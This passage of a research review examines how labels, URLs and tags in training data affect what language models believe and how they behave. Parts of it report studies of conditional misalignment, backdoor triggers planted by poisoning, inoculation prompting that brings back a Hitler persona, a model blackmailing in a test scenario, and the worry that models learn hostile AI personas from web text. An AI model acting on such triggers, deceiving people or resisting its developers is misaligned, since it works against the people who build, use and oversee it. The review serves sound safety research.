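The labels made no consistent difference. Averaged over the four columns, models treated the claims as false 9% of the time after training on labelled documents and 15% after training on unlabelled ones. Most of that gap comes from the dentist column, where the result for unlabelled documents is very uncertain.

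The last row is for Penman's own method, which changes the training updates instead of the text. An extra network edits the gradients so that the model learns the content as fiction. Penman trained this network to imitate a copy of Qwen that had been told the documents were fictional. The result shows that a model of this size can store a claim together with the fact that it is invented, so lack of capacity doesn't explain why the labels failed. But the result is weak evidence about ordinary pretraining, which includes no such network. The method also stopped working when the learning rate was lower than the one used to train the network.

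The wording of a label may matter. In informal fine-tuning tests, LessWrong user gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's rebuttal, significantly lowered the models' belief in its claims. The post gives no figures, so the evidence is tentative. The suggested explanation is that real text often attributes stories to authors and quotes experts who disagree, but rarely starts by denying everything that follows.

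### A tag that states the fact

The opposite result appears when a tag helps predict the documents' content. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. A tag before each document stated the fact that the document assumed, and they masked the tag from the loss. They then tested the model with tags stating facts it had not seen in training.

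An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The tag contained no wording about reliability, but the training documents always agreed with the tagged text, and that seems to have been enough to raise the rate.

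The belief was shallower than one learned from thousands of documents about a single fact. The model abandoned its answer more often when a user challenged it, and did worse on events after its training data ended. Sutradhar and Roger also searched the model's internal activations for words such as "false" and "wrong", which appeared no more often for a false fact in the tag than for true facts. That makes it less likely that the model was only pretending to believe the false fact.

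In the same study, models trained in the usual way on a single false fact became worse at telling real people and places from invented ones, while the model with the tag kept most of this ability. The tag may have helped limit the effect of the false material, but the tagged training also included some true facts and ordinary instructions. Removing only the tag would show how much it contributed.

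### Source judgement in finished models

Models that ignore a disclaimer in training can still use one in a prompt, so how they judge sources in conversation is a separate question. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark, gives models documents with URLs attached. In one task, the only source that answers a factual question is untrustworthy, and the model should decline to answer. In others, the model should prefer the more trustworthy of two sources or leave dubious material out of a summary.

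A good score here wouldn't show that the model had used the URL tags, because a page's style also reveals its source. Swapping the URLs between reliable and unreliable pages would separate the effect of the URL from that of the style.

Naming a source in a prompt has a large effect on models' answers, even with no record to show that the source is reliable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gave models a wrong answer and varied who supported it. The models adopted the answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user stated it as a personal belief. On most models, a user's report that a lookup tool had returned the answer worked almost as well as a real tool result.

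Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how models use a source's track record. Six models read about two villagers who forecast the level of a river for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely claims were to be true when one or the other villager supported them. Some claims were new forecasts, and others explained events in the village, either by natural causes such as goat pens or by spirits.

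The table shows how many points higher the ratings were when the more accurate villager supported the claim:

| Model | New forecasts | Natural causes | Spirits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

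All six models used the record to judge new forecasts, and five used it for natural causes. The models barely used it for claims about spirits, partly because they found spirits so implausible. But when Guan told them that they lived in a village where spirits exist, the gap remained in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen.

In another of Guan's experiments, the models seemed to match speakers to a style of language more than to judge their reliability. They rated meaningless statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. In earlier research, people had rated New Age statements as more credible when they were attributed to the physicist (4.34 versus 3.69 on a seven-point scale). The models mostly gave higher ratings when the speaker was the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, leaving them equally meaningless, the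 models mostly favored the physicist. They seem to have used knowledge of genre, but the experiment included only two statements of each kind.

These models had all been through post-training, which teaches assistants how to handle evidence and religion. Guan notes that comparing them with their base versions would help show how much of the pattern comes from pretraining.

### Why some labels work and others don't

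Most of these results make sense if a label affects learning only when it predicts something about the rest of the training data. Berglund et al. and Krasheninnikov et al. gave their sources different track records, and the models learned the difference. In the experiments on credible names, all the documents about a claim agreed with each other, whoever they quoted. The agreement rate $a$ from the earlier calculation was therefore 100% for every version, and a source's credibility did not help predict what the other documents said.

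The same is true of documents marked as false. Thousands of documents with the same label repeat the claim, so learning it from one always lowers the loss on the others, whatever the label. A model could do just as well in training by learning that the claim holds only in labelled documents. But no unlabelled document contradicts the claim, so training doesn't penalize the model for repeating it elsewhere. The experiments suggest that models don't keep a claim tied to its label unless something in training makes them.

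This would also explain why disclaimers work better on egregious claims. Pretraining text contradicts an inverse cube law of gravity many times over, which already favors keeping that claim separate, but it doesn't contradict claims about an invented dentist.

Fiction authors are harder to explain. Pretraining gives models evidence that text under a novelist's name is not factual, because events in novels seldom turn up in the news. But it also gives them evidence about well-known institutions, and adding those made no difference. Perhaps the models treat a serious-looking article as ordinary non-fiction whether the institute it names is real or invented. In that case, they had learned more about genres than about particular names.

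Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. A small experiment could train a model on documents about 100 false claims, all labelled as false, and add unlabelled pages that contradict 50 of them. If a label affects the model only when other training data shows that the label is accurate, the added pages should also make the model less likely to treat the other 50 claims as true. If they don't, the explanation is probably wrong.

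If this is right, tags could work better in pretraining than in these fine-tuning experiments, because a web corpus supplies the missing contrast. News sites and encyclopedias often agree about real events and rarely confirm the events in fan fiction. But the contrast is much less clear than in the experiments, since many pages about the same invented characters agree with each other. If this is right, a developer who labels stories about AI as fiction also can't rely on the meaning of the word "fiction" alone.

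### An experiment for pretraining

Researchers would have to vary reliability, genre and fiction labels separately to settle the question for pretraining, because the three are correlated on the real web. Fanfiction.net is a different genre from Wikipedia, its stories are invented, and other sites seldom confirm them. If a model treated a statement from Fanfiction.net as false, any of these differences could be the reason.

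Researchers could instead add pages from about 100 invented websites to an ordinary corpus. The pages would make claims about invented people, so that the model couldn't know the answers already. The websites would differ in three ways:

- **Reliability:** untagged pages elsewhere in the corpus agree with the site 50%, 75% or 95% of the time.
- **Genre:** the site publishes either encyclopedia entries or short stories, and its tag names the genre.
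- **Fiction label:** the tag either includes the word "fiction" or doesn't.

This gives 12 combinations, with eight or nine websites for each. The most useful would be the odd ones, such as encyclopedia entries labelled as fiction that other pages nearly always confirm, because they separate the meaning of the label from the site's track record. Every claim should appear equally often, since Allen-Zhu and Li showed that repetition strongly affects what a model stores.

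Each website would also make some claims that no other page mentions. After a MeCo-style cooldown on untagged text about other subjects, researchers would ask the model about these claims without a tag. If the model believes claims from more reliable sites more often, it has learned to weigh sources. If its belief depends on genre but not reliability, the tag works as a genre label. If it believes claims from sites labelled "fiction" less often than claims from other sites of the same reliability and genre, the word itself has an effect.

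The researchers should then repeat the questions with the site's tag in front, because a model that doesn't repeat a claim may have learned it without treating it as true, or may never have learned it. If the model gives the site's answer with the tag but not without it, it has stored the claim as one made by that site. Also running both tests just before the cooldown would show whether untagged training weakens this distinction.

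Two control runs are necessary. One would use the same pages without tags, because a model might recognize a short story from its text alone. The other would assign the tags to pages at random. At the size of the main MeCo experiment, the three runs would take about 4,600 GPU hours in total. A smaller model would take less compute, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues first noticed their effect at 1 billion parameters, so a negative result from a much smaller model would be hard to interpret.

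## Fine-tuning studies of behaviour that appears only when a label is present

A model can answer well without a tag and still answer quite differently when one appears. An untagged test measures $p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$, and a good score on it does not limit how much a tag can change $p(\text{answer} \mid \text{tag}, \text{question})$. MeCo's cooldown restored untagged performance, but the model still responded to tags afterwards.

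Dependence on a label is useful for deliberate steering, but it's a problem if a string that looks like a tag changes the model's answers when nobody intended it to, for instance because a user pastes in a web page with its address at the top. Fine-tuning studies have found very strong dependence of this kind in models that look normal without the label.

### A mark that always gives the right answer

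Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three open models on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. The right option was always marked "(Reward: 5)" and the wrong ones "(Reward: 0)". Every training answer was correct, and a model could produce it by solving the question or by reading the mark, with the same training loss either way.

They then moved the high mark to a wrong option. The table shows how often each model chose that option, compared with a model fine-tuned on the same questions without marks. The last column gives each model's accuracy, averaged over four versions trained with different words in the mark.

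| Model | Follows the mark to a wrong option | Same test, trained without marks | Accuracy with no mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.0% | 16.4% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 12.7% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 12.3% | 72% |

With no mark in the question, these models scored only 2 to 8 points lower than models trained without marks. Someone who ran only that test would see a slightly weaker model and have no reason to suspect that adding a mark could reduce its accuracy to nearly zero.

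The choice of word in the label made little difference during training. Models trained with "(Florp: 5)", a nonsense word, followed it on 99% to 100% of questions, which resembles the MeCo result with hashed domain names. Changing the word between training and testing had a larger effect. A Qwen model trained on "Reward" followed "points" on 96% of questions, "Florp" on 81%, "Temperature" on 55% and "Cost" on 23%. It also followed labels in formats it had never trained on, including "(Quality: High)" on 80% of questions. So a model's existing knowledge of words affects which other labels will have the same effect as the one it was trained on.

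Telling the models to ignore the mark made almost no difference. With that instruction in the prompt, Qwen still followed the misleading mark on 97% of questions and Gemma on 100%, though Jia and Wu tried only one wording. Adding the instruction to the training examples didn't help either. The mark was still correct in all of those examples, so training didn't favour ignoring it.

It's less clear how much of the dependence comes from training with marks. A Qwen model fine-tuned on general instructions, with no marks and no CommonsenseQA, followed the misleading mark on 59.7% of questions. Jia and Wu raise the possibility that models already tend to trust such marks, and that ordinary CommonsenseQA training may suppress this tendency while training with marks doesn't. They note that testing the original models would help settle the question.

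### Reliability and the share of marked examples

The models depended more on the mark when it had been more reliable in training. On ARC-Challenge, a Qwen model followed misleading marks on 5% of questions if the mark had been right half the time in training, and on 95% if it had always been right. On multiple-choice versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems, the models began to depend strongly on the mark when its reliability reached about 0.88 for Llama, 0.89 for Qwen and 0.94 for Gemma.

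A short calculation gives numbers in the same region. Suppose that the model's own answer is right with probability $a$, the mark is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. When the two disagree, the odds in favour of the mark are

$$\frac{p\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-p)},$$

so following the mark is the better policy once $p > a$. With half-reliable marks in training, the models scored 81% to 87% on unmarked GSM8K problems, a little below the reliability at which dependence set in. Jia and Wu suggest a different reason, that following a mark may simply be an easier rule to learn than solving the problem. They didn't measure how hard either rule is to learn, and both explanations could be true.

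The GSM8K results also show that an untagged test can reveal the problem. With perfectly reliable marks, accuracy on unmarked questions fell to between 32% and 41%. The reason for the contrast with CommonsenseQA is unknown because the training recipes for the two benchmarks differed in several ways.

Marking a small share of the training examples was enough for a misleading mark to lower accuracy. In one set of runs, 61 of the 6,000 training questions (about 1%) were marked. Accuracy under a misleading mark was 48% for Gemma and 50% for Qwen, compared with 82% and 67% in separate control runs with no marked examples. When 10% of the questions were marked, accuracy was 8% for Gemma and 10% for Qwen. Each result comes from a single run, but together they suggest that a large amount of unlabelled data may not by itself make a model ignore labels. This matters for interleaving as well as for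 cooldowns.

Jia and Wu also checked for *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. They asked the models eight open-ended questions commonly used to detect it, with and without a system prompt about rewards. A judge model flagged none of the 4,608 answers it scored from models trained with marks, and four from the control models, one of which was a safe refusal. The result depends on one judge and one set of questions, but it isn't surprising, because the training answers were all correct even though the models learned a bad way of choosing them.

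### Misbehaviour that returns with its training context

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on data known to cause emergent misalignment and used common methods to suppress it. They then asked the models the same eight questions with and without a cue from that data.

In the simplest design, recipes for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. The cue was a mention of fish or the sea, as in a question about making a quick buck "in the maritime industry". Other designs used code with hidden security holes, with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string as the cue. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or praise for extremists.

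| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code first, then 10,000 harmless chats | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

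The fourth row is the closest of these to a cooldown, because the harmless data came last. Its result is also the weakest, at 0.41%, or about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from each of three training runs). Dubiński and colleagues are right that the model passes a standard test while some of the behaviour remains, and they found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. But harmless training at the end left far less of the behaviour than mixing harmless data in throughout, which left it at 22.3% under the same cue. The two designs used different amounts of data, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the position of harmless data in training could matter a lot.

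The cue doesn't have to match the training data closely. Experiments on *inoculation prompting* showed this. In this method, developers put a request for the bad behaviour before each bad training example and leave it out when people use the model, hoping that the model will link the behaviour to the request. In one case, the training data taught GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Hitler when a formatting instruction was present, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so in 31% of answers. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Rates were also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

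A second inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, was much more predictable, and only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back. Because prompts differ in this way, it's hard to know in advance which strings will act as triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that brought back a suppressed behaviour most strongly put the model into an internal state like the one the training prompt produced. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning, though the evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours.

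### Training that removes a trigger

Training on unlabelled text seems to remove a learned response to a label only slowly. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch to German after a trigger phrase. At least 1,700 further steps on clean text weakened the response only gradually. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that 20 steps on clean text, about 84 million tokens, had no effect. When 1% of the documents contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation, 20 steps removed the response.

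This difference makes sense because keeping the triggered response doesn't raise a model's loss on text without the trigger, so training on that text does little to change it. MeCo's main cooldown is about 190 times as long as the clean training in that second study, but it has the same limitation: it contains no tags, so it doesn't directly teach the model what to do when a tag appears.

Unlabelled data can even strengthen the link to a label. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, had a copy of Qwen3-8B with instructions to speak German write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on those lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's. Their explanation is that the first dataset leaves it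 unclear whether the trait belongs to the task or to the name, and the ordinary lists resolve this. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when the label is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ is the number of labelled examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples match the labelled ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the label. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, $L$ is 0.03 for 5,000 labelled examples alone and 0.76 after adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones. If the clean data is unrelated, it stays at 0.03.

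MeCo's cooldown mostly lacks this contrast because its untagged Wikipedia pages look like the tagged ones from earlier in training. That is evidence that a page's character doesn't depend on having a tag. A cooldown that left out some kinds of source would have more contrast, and might make the model more likely to write like those sources only when their tags are present. Clarke and colleagues didn't test pretraining, so their results only suggest that this is worth checking.

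Several methods work better than adding unlabelled data:

- **Normal answers under the label.** Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with good ones. The bad behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in proportion. Putting good examples under a variety of other prompts also reduced its appearance elsewhere.
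- **The same answer with and without the label.** Gautam and Shah, in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, collected about 200 answers that a model gave without the inoculation prompt, then trained it to give the same answers with the prompt. Misalignment under the prompt fell from between 29% and 40% to nearly zero in three models. Training on 200 ordinary instructions helped only partly.
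- **Training on the model's own answers.** Dubiński and colleagues got 11.6% misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt when GPT-4.1 trained on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, and 21.6% when another model had written them. This didn't help Qwen3-32B in a similar test.
- **Reasoning in the training data.** In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the prompt was 18.4% in the original set-up, 6.3% when another model had reasoned before answering, and 3.1% when the training data included that reasoning.

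### How far this applies to URLs

The main result from Jia and Wu probably carries over least to pretraining with metadata. Their mark always settles a choice between five options, which provides up to 2.3 bits of information. A URL doesn't point to an answer, and in the KoCo experiment a correct tag improved predictions by only about 0.04 bits per token compared with a random one. A pretraining corpus also contains a huge number of domains, each with pages on many subjects, whereas the fine-tuning data had a single mark with two values.

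A zero-shot test by Gao and colleagues also gives some direct evidence that the MeCo model depends less on URLs than the fine-tuned models did on their marks. The 4chan address lowered the MeCo model's scores by at most 2.9 points, and the drop should have been far larger if the dependence were as heavy. The fine-tuning studies still show that good untagged scores don't rule out extreme dependence on a label.

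Dubiński and colleagues' results are closer in one respect, because their cues are features of the context and don't identify an answer. But the bad behaviour was tied to its context much more tightly than a website's content is to its domain name, and the models were already trained assistants. Neither study includes a pretraining cooldown. Attaching a label only to harmful documents would resemble these experiments much more than attaching URLs does.

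### A four-way test for a cooled-down model

Jia and Wu propose an audit in which researchers remove a label, put it in the right place, and put it in the wrong place, while keeping the question fixed. For a model that has been through a cooldown, the natural version uses four forms of every prompt. These are possible tags for a set of trivia questions:

| Condition | Example | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
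| No tag | the bare question | Ordinary use |
| Matching tag | www.factmonster.com | Does a suitable source help? |
| Misleading tag | boards.4chan.org | Does an unsuitable source hurt? |
| Invented tag | www.factquizmaster.com | Does any tag change the answers? |

The matching and misleading domains should be about equally common in the training corpus, because otherwise a difference in their effects could reflect the model's familiarity with them. Each condition needs several tags, because the Hitler experiments showed how unpredictable the effect of a single string can be. The invented tags should include both random strings and plausible names. If random strings have as much effect as real domains, the model is reacting to the tag's format. If plausible names have an effect and random strings don't, the model is using what the names suggest.

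A standard model should take the same test as a control. The quantity of interest is then

$$D = (S_{\text{match}} - S_{\text{mislead}})_{\text{tagged}} - (S_{\text{match}} - S_{\text{mislead}})_{\text{standard}},$$

where $S$ is the score in each condition. For the MeCo model on zero-shot CommonsenseQA, the first bracket is $60.9 - 53.6 = 7.3$ points. The second is still unknown. Running the test on the last checkpoint before the cooldown as well would show how much of the dependence the cooldown removes.

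If a misleading tag turns 10% of answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, the average score doesn't change. Researchers should therefore count the individual questions whose answers change. Using the same questions in every condition also reduces noise. If 5% of answers go from right to wrong and 3% go from wrong to right on 1,000 questions, the score falls by 2 points with a standard error of about 0.9, so detecting small effects takes several thousand questions.

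The test should use open-ended prompts, both short and long, as well as multiple-choice questions, with the same four conditions for each. A URL could change how hostile, flattering or careless the model is without changing its factual answers. Rare behaviour needs many samples, because even if 800 answers contain nothing bad, the true rate could be nearly 0.4%, about the level that remained in GPT-4o after 10,000 harmless chats. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers in each condition, none of them bad.

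Developers who use metadata conditioning have an advantage over someone looking for an unknown trigger, because they have a list of every tag in the corpus and can run a short version of the test on thousands of them. If a tag causes bad behaviour, they could train the model to give its untagged answers when that tag is present, but they could then no longer use the tag to steer the model.

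## Arguments and evidence for using tags in alignment

The web has a lot of text about AI systems that deceive people, resist shutdown or try to take over the world. Some of it is science fiction, and some is research on how AI could go wrong. A language model learns from this text what an "AI assistant" is like, and a developer later tells the model that it is one. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), the DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, raised the concern that such text could make models misaligned, meaning they act against the intentions of the people who build and use them.

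Developers could use metadata conditioning as a remedy by leaving stories about hostile AI, accounts of real misbehaviour and low-quality text in the corpus, but putting a tag in front of them. People would then use the model without the tag. If this worked, the model would learn the material without imitating it.

No one appears to have published a test of this proposal on ordinary web text about AI. The case for it rests on evidence that such text affects models and on experiments with related methods.

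### Filtering, tagging and adding good examples

Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* compares tagging problematic text with filtering it out and with adding stories about AI systems that behave well. It argues that a filter has to catch roughly 90% of the problematic text to work, whereas a model trained with tags could learn to recognise similar untagged text.

Filtering also removes useful knowledge. Commenting on an early write-up of *Alignment Pretraining*, a 2025 experiment on text about AI, one reader pointed out that such text contains most of the information about which AI actions people consider good or bad. A model that never saw it might still discover a way to cheat during later training, and would then have less context for recognising the cheating as wrong. One of the researchers added that a model trained on filtered data would probably reason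 worse about AI risk, which matters if people want its help with safety research or policy.

Filtering has an advantage over tagging when the knowledge itself is dangerous. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues in the Transformer article for removing discussions of security measures from the training data, so that a misaligned AI would have to work out how to get around them. Tagging can't provide this protection because it is meant to let the model keep the knowledge.

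A tag that only marks fiction would also miss some of the relevant text. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had trained on published transcripts from the company's own research, which were genuine. A model should believe an accurate report of misbehaviour without imitating it, so evidence that tags can make a model believe a source less doesn't settle whether they can keep the behaviour in tagged text from spreading to the model's own. The tag would have to help the model distinguish the AI in the document from the AI it is supposed to be.

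### Metadata in *Conditioning Predictive Models*

The idea of using metadata to make models safer is older than MeCo. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) considered how to get useful work from a powerful model that only predicts text. If a user gives it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the most likely continuation might be a parody, or an essay on why the problem is hard. If every training document carried its URL and date, the user could instead prompt the model with the URL of a specialist research forum and a future date, which should make it more likely to predict serious research.

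A URL doesn't reveal whether a human or an AI wrote the text, though, and Hubinger and colleagues consider this the greater danger. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably the work of humans in 1990, but almost certainly that of a computer by 2022. Similarly, a model asked for an unusually good solution to a hard problem might infer that a future AI wrote it. If it inferred that this AI was hostile, it would produce its best guess at what a hostile AI would write.

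They recommend that tags in training always be genuine, since a model that has seen false ones may learn to discount them. They also recommend putting the metadata at random points inside documents, between special markers. A developer could then insert the opening marker anywhere in a text and see which source the model predicts. This would measure the factor $p(f \mid \text{context})$, the model's estimate of the latent source. A model trained with MeCo can't be relied on for this, because MeCo puts tags only at the start of documents and masks them from the loss.

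Hubinger and colleagues wanted users to supply a tag to get a particular kind of text. Korbak and colleagues' "good" token also works this way, as does the Wikipedia tag that made MeCo's output less toxic. Containment is harder because it has to work when the prompt contains no tag.

### How much text about AI affects behaviour

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the main controlled test of whether text about AI changes how a model behaves. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of *midtraining*, a late stage of pretraining with longer and better documents. For one model, they filtered out documents about AI or hostile non-human minds, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents. For others, they added synthetic papers, news articles and stories in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice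 and acted either well or badly. The synthetic text was about 1% of the total.

The test by Tice and colleagues has 4,174 two-option questions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effects would carry over to situations the documents hadn't covered.

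The table shows how often models chose the misaligned option on the questions with matching documents. Every model had the same post-training, and the last column shows results with a system prompt that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 28% |
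| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Bad examples added in a final 1 billion tokens | 74% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good examples added in midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Good examples added in a final 1 billion tokens | 1% | 9% |

A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so 45% is weak evidence that ordinary web text gives a model hostile dispositions. The filter also removed most neutral discussion of AI, so the drop to 31% can't be attributed to removing hostile stories alone. The bad examples added late in training are much clearer evidence of harm, because they raised the rate well above chance. They also raised it to 68% on the held-back questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

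Bad examples spread throughout training did much less harm. They didn't change results on the held-back questions before post-training, and after it the model was better aligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. That would be a reason to keep such text in the corpus, but they trained each model only once and couldn't explain some other results from the late stages.

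Adding good examples worked far better than filtering. When good examples were used throughout, adding filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices before post-training only from 9% to 4%. Good examples also lowered the average score across seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. They are still the baseline that tagging has to improve on, since they reduced misaligned choices to a low level without tags or filtering.

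Tice and colleagues found that good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment when the model was later fine-tuned on harmful data. O'Brien, one of the researchers, says this data consisted of risky advice. In the early write-up, harmless fine-tuning on multiple-choice and Python questions didn't make the models trained with good examples less aligned, but it mostly undid the benefits of post-training in the model trained on ordinary web text.

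### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same synthetic documents on a model similar to o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of good examples, another on 340 million tokens of bad ones, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

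On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the model trained on good examples did best and the model trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models were much better aligned. In seven tests of chat behaviour, the models trained on good and bad examples were usually about equal, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The model trained on good examples did better on a blackmail scenario, and the model trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly.

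The two studies agree about the direction of the effect on short questions, the only kind Tice and colleagues used. OpenAI's results cast doubt on whether the effect extends to realistic tasks, which the 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to attempt. The amount of synthetic text probably isn't the main reason OpenAI found a smaller effect, because Tice and colleagues got very large changes with only about 500 million tokens in midtraining. The cause isn't clear, because OpenAI also used a different model, let it reason before it answered, and trained it with reinforcement learning.

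The content of the documents could matter too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a written specification of how the model should behave, then gave them ordinary alignment training. They report that this substantially reduced misaligned behaviour on agentic tasks. Two models with the same alignment training could also adopt different values, depending on the specification in the documents. OpenAI had left out safety training to isolate the effect of its own documents, so its test couldn't show whether those documents would have made later alignment training more effective.

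In OpenAI's experiment, bad examples did little harm in chat and sometimes seemed to help. OpenAI suggests that learning about alignment failures may help a model learn good behaviour from reinforcement learning, particularly if the bad material comes with context, such as control sequences like Korbak and colleagues' tokens. The experiment did not use such sequences.

People also disagree about how much ordinary web text contributes to misbehaviour in finished models. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes Claude Opus 4's blackmail in a test scenario mainly to internet text that depicts AI as evil and concerned with its own survival. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that one more story makes very little difference among all the stories about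 good and bad AIs and people. That is a good reason to keep writing about AI risk, but it doesn't show that the combined effect of those stories is small. Turner himself told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

### Marking harmful text instead of removing it

Several groups have trained models on harmful text that carries a marker. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a special token meaning "potentially unsafe" at random points in unsafe passages, at a rate of about 5% of their length, and never in safe text. The model learns to predict this token, so the token's probability serves as a warning during generation. A search procedure then drops continuations where the token has become likely. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same token and varies when it first appears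 in pretraining.

This approach doesn't require the model to keep harmful text separate from its default behaviour. The model might still tend to write something harmful, but the search procedure would catch it. However, the procedure protects only people who use it, and someone who downloads the model can turn it off.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, kept harmful documents and added short first-person moral comments to them. They did the same for an equal number of harmless documents, so that 10% of the corpus had comments. Each comment followed the token that would later mark the start of the assistant's turn, and they masked that token from the loss.

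In tests of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, attempts to get harmful answers from the model trained with comments succeeded 1.7% of the time, 63% less often than for the model trained without them. That implies a baseline of only about 4.6% and an improvement of roughly three percentage points. Filtering out the harmful documents didn't help. Training on the comments while masking the harmful text from the loss gave worse results than training on both, which suggests the model benefited from learning to predict the harmful text. These results are preliminary, and the group released a full paper with larger models in August 2026.

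The benefit disappeared when post-training used a different token for the assistant's turn, because the good behaviour was tied to the original token. Losing good behaviour when its token changes is the opposite of the risk from tagging bad behaviour, which is that the tag could elicit it. Tice and colleagues tried a related idea, training on 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a new token. Telling the model that it was this character made it better aligned than the model trained on ordinary web text, but worked much less well than their main synthetic documents. The stories were less similar to the test questions, and much of their text was plot and scenery.

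The closest test of containment comes from O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They gave a 120-billion-parameter base model a new token that stood for a "quarantine" mode. They then trained it on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AIs that misbehave in this mode and behave well outside it, along with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. After basic chat training, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing harmful financial, medical or sports advice, using a system prompt that put the model in quarantine mode.

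They then tested the model without the token. The last row of the table is for a model that had the same harmful fine-tuning and system prompts but no quarantine documents.

| Model and system prompt at test time | Risky advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine documents, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine documents, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Quarantine documents, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
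| Quarantine documents, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |
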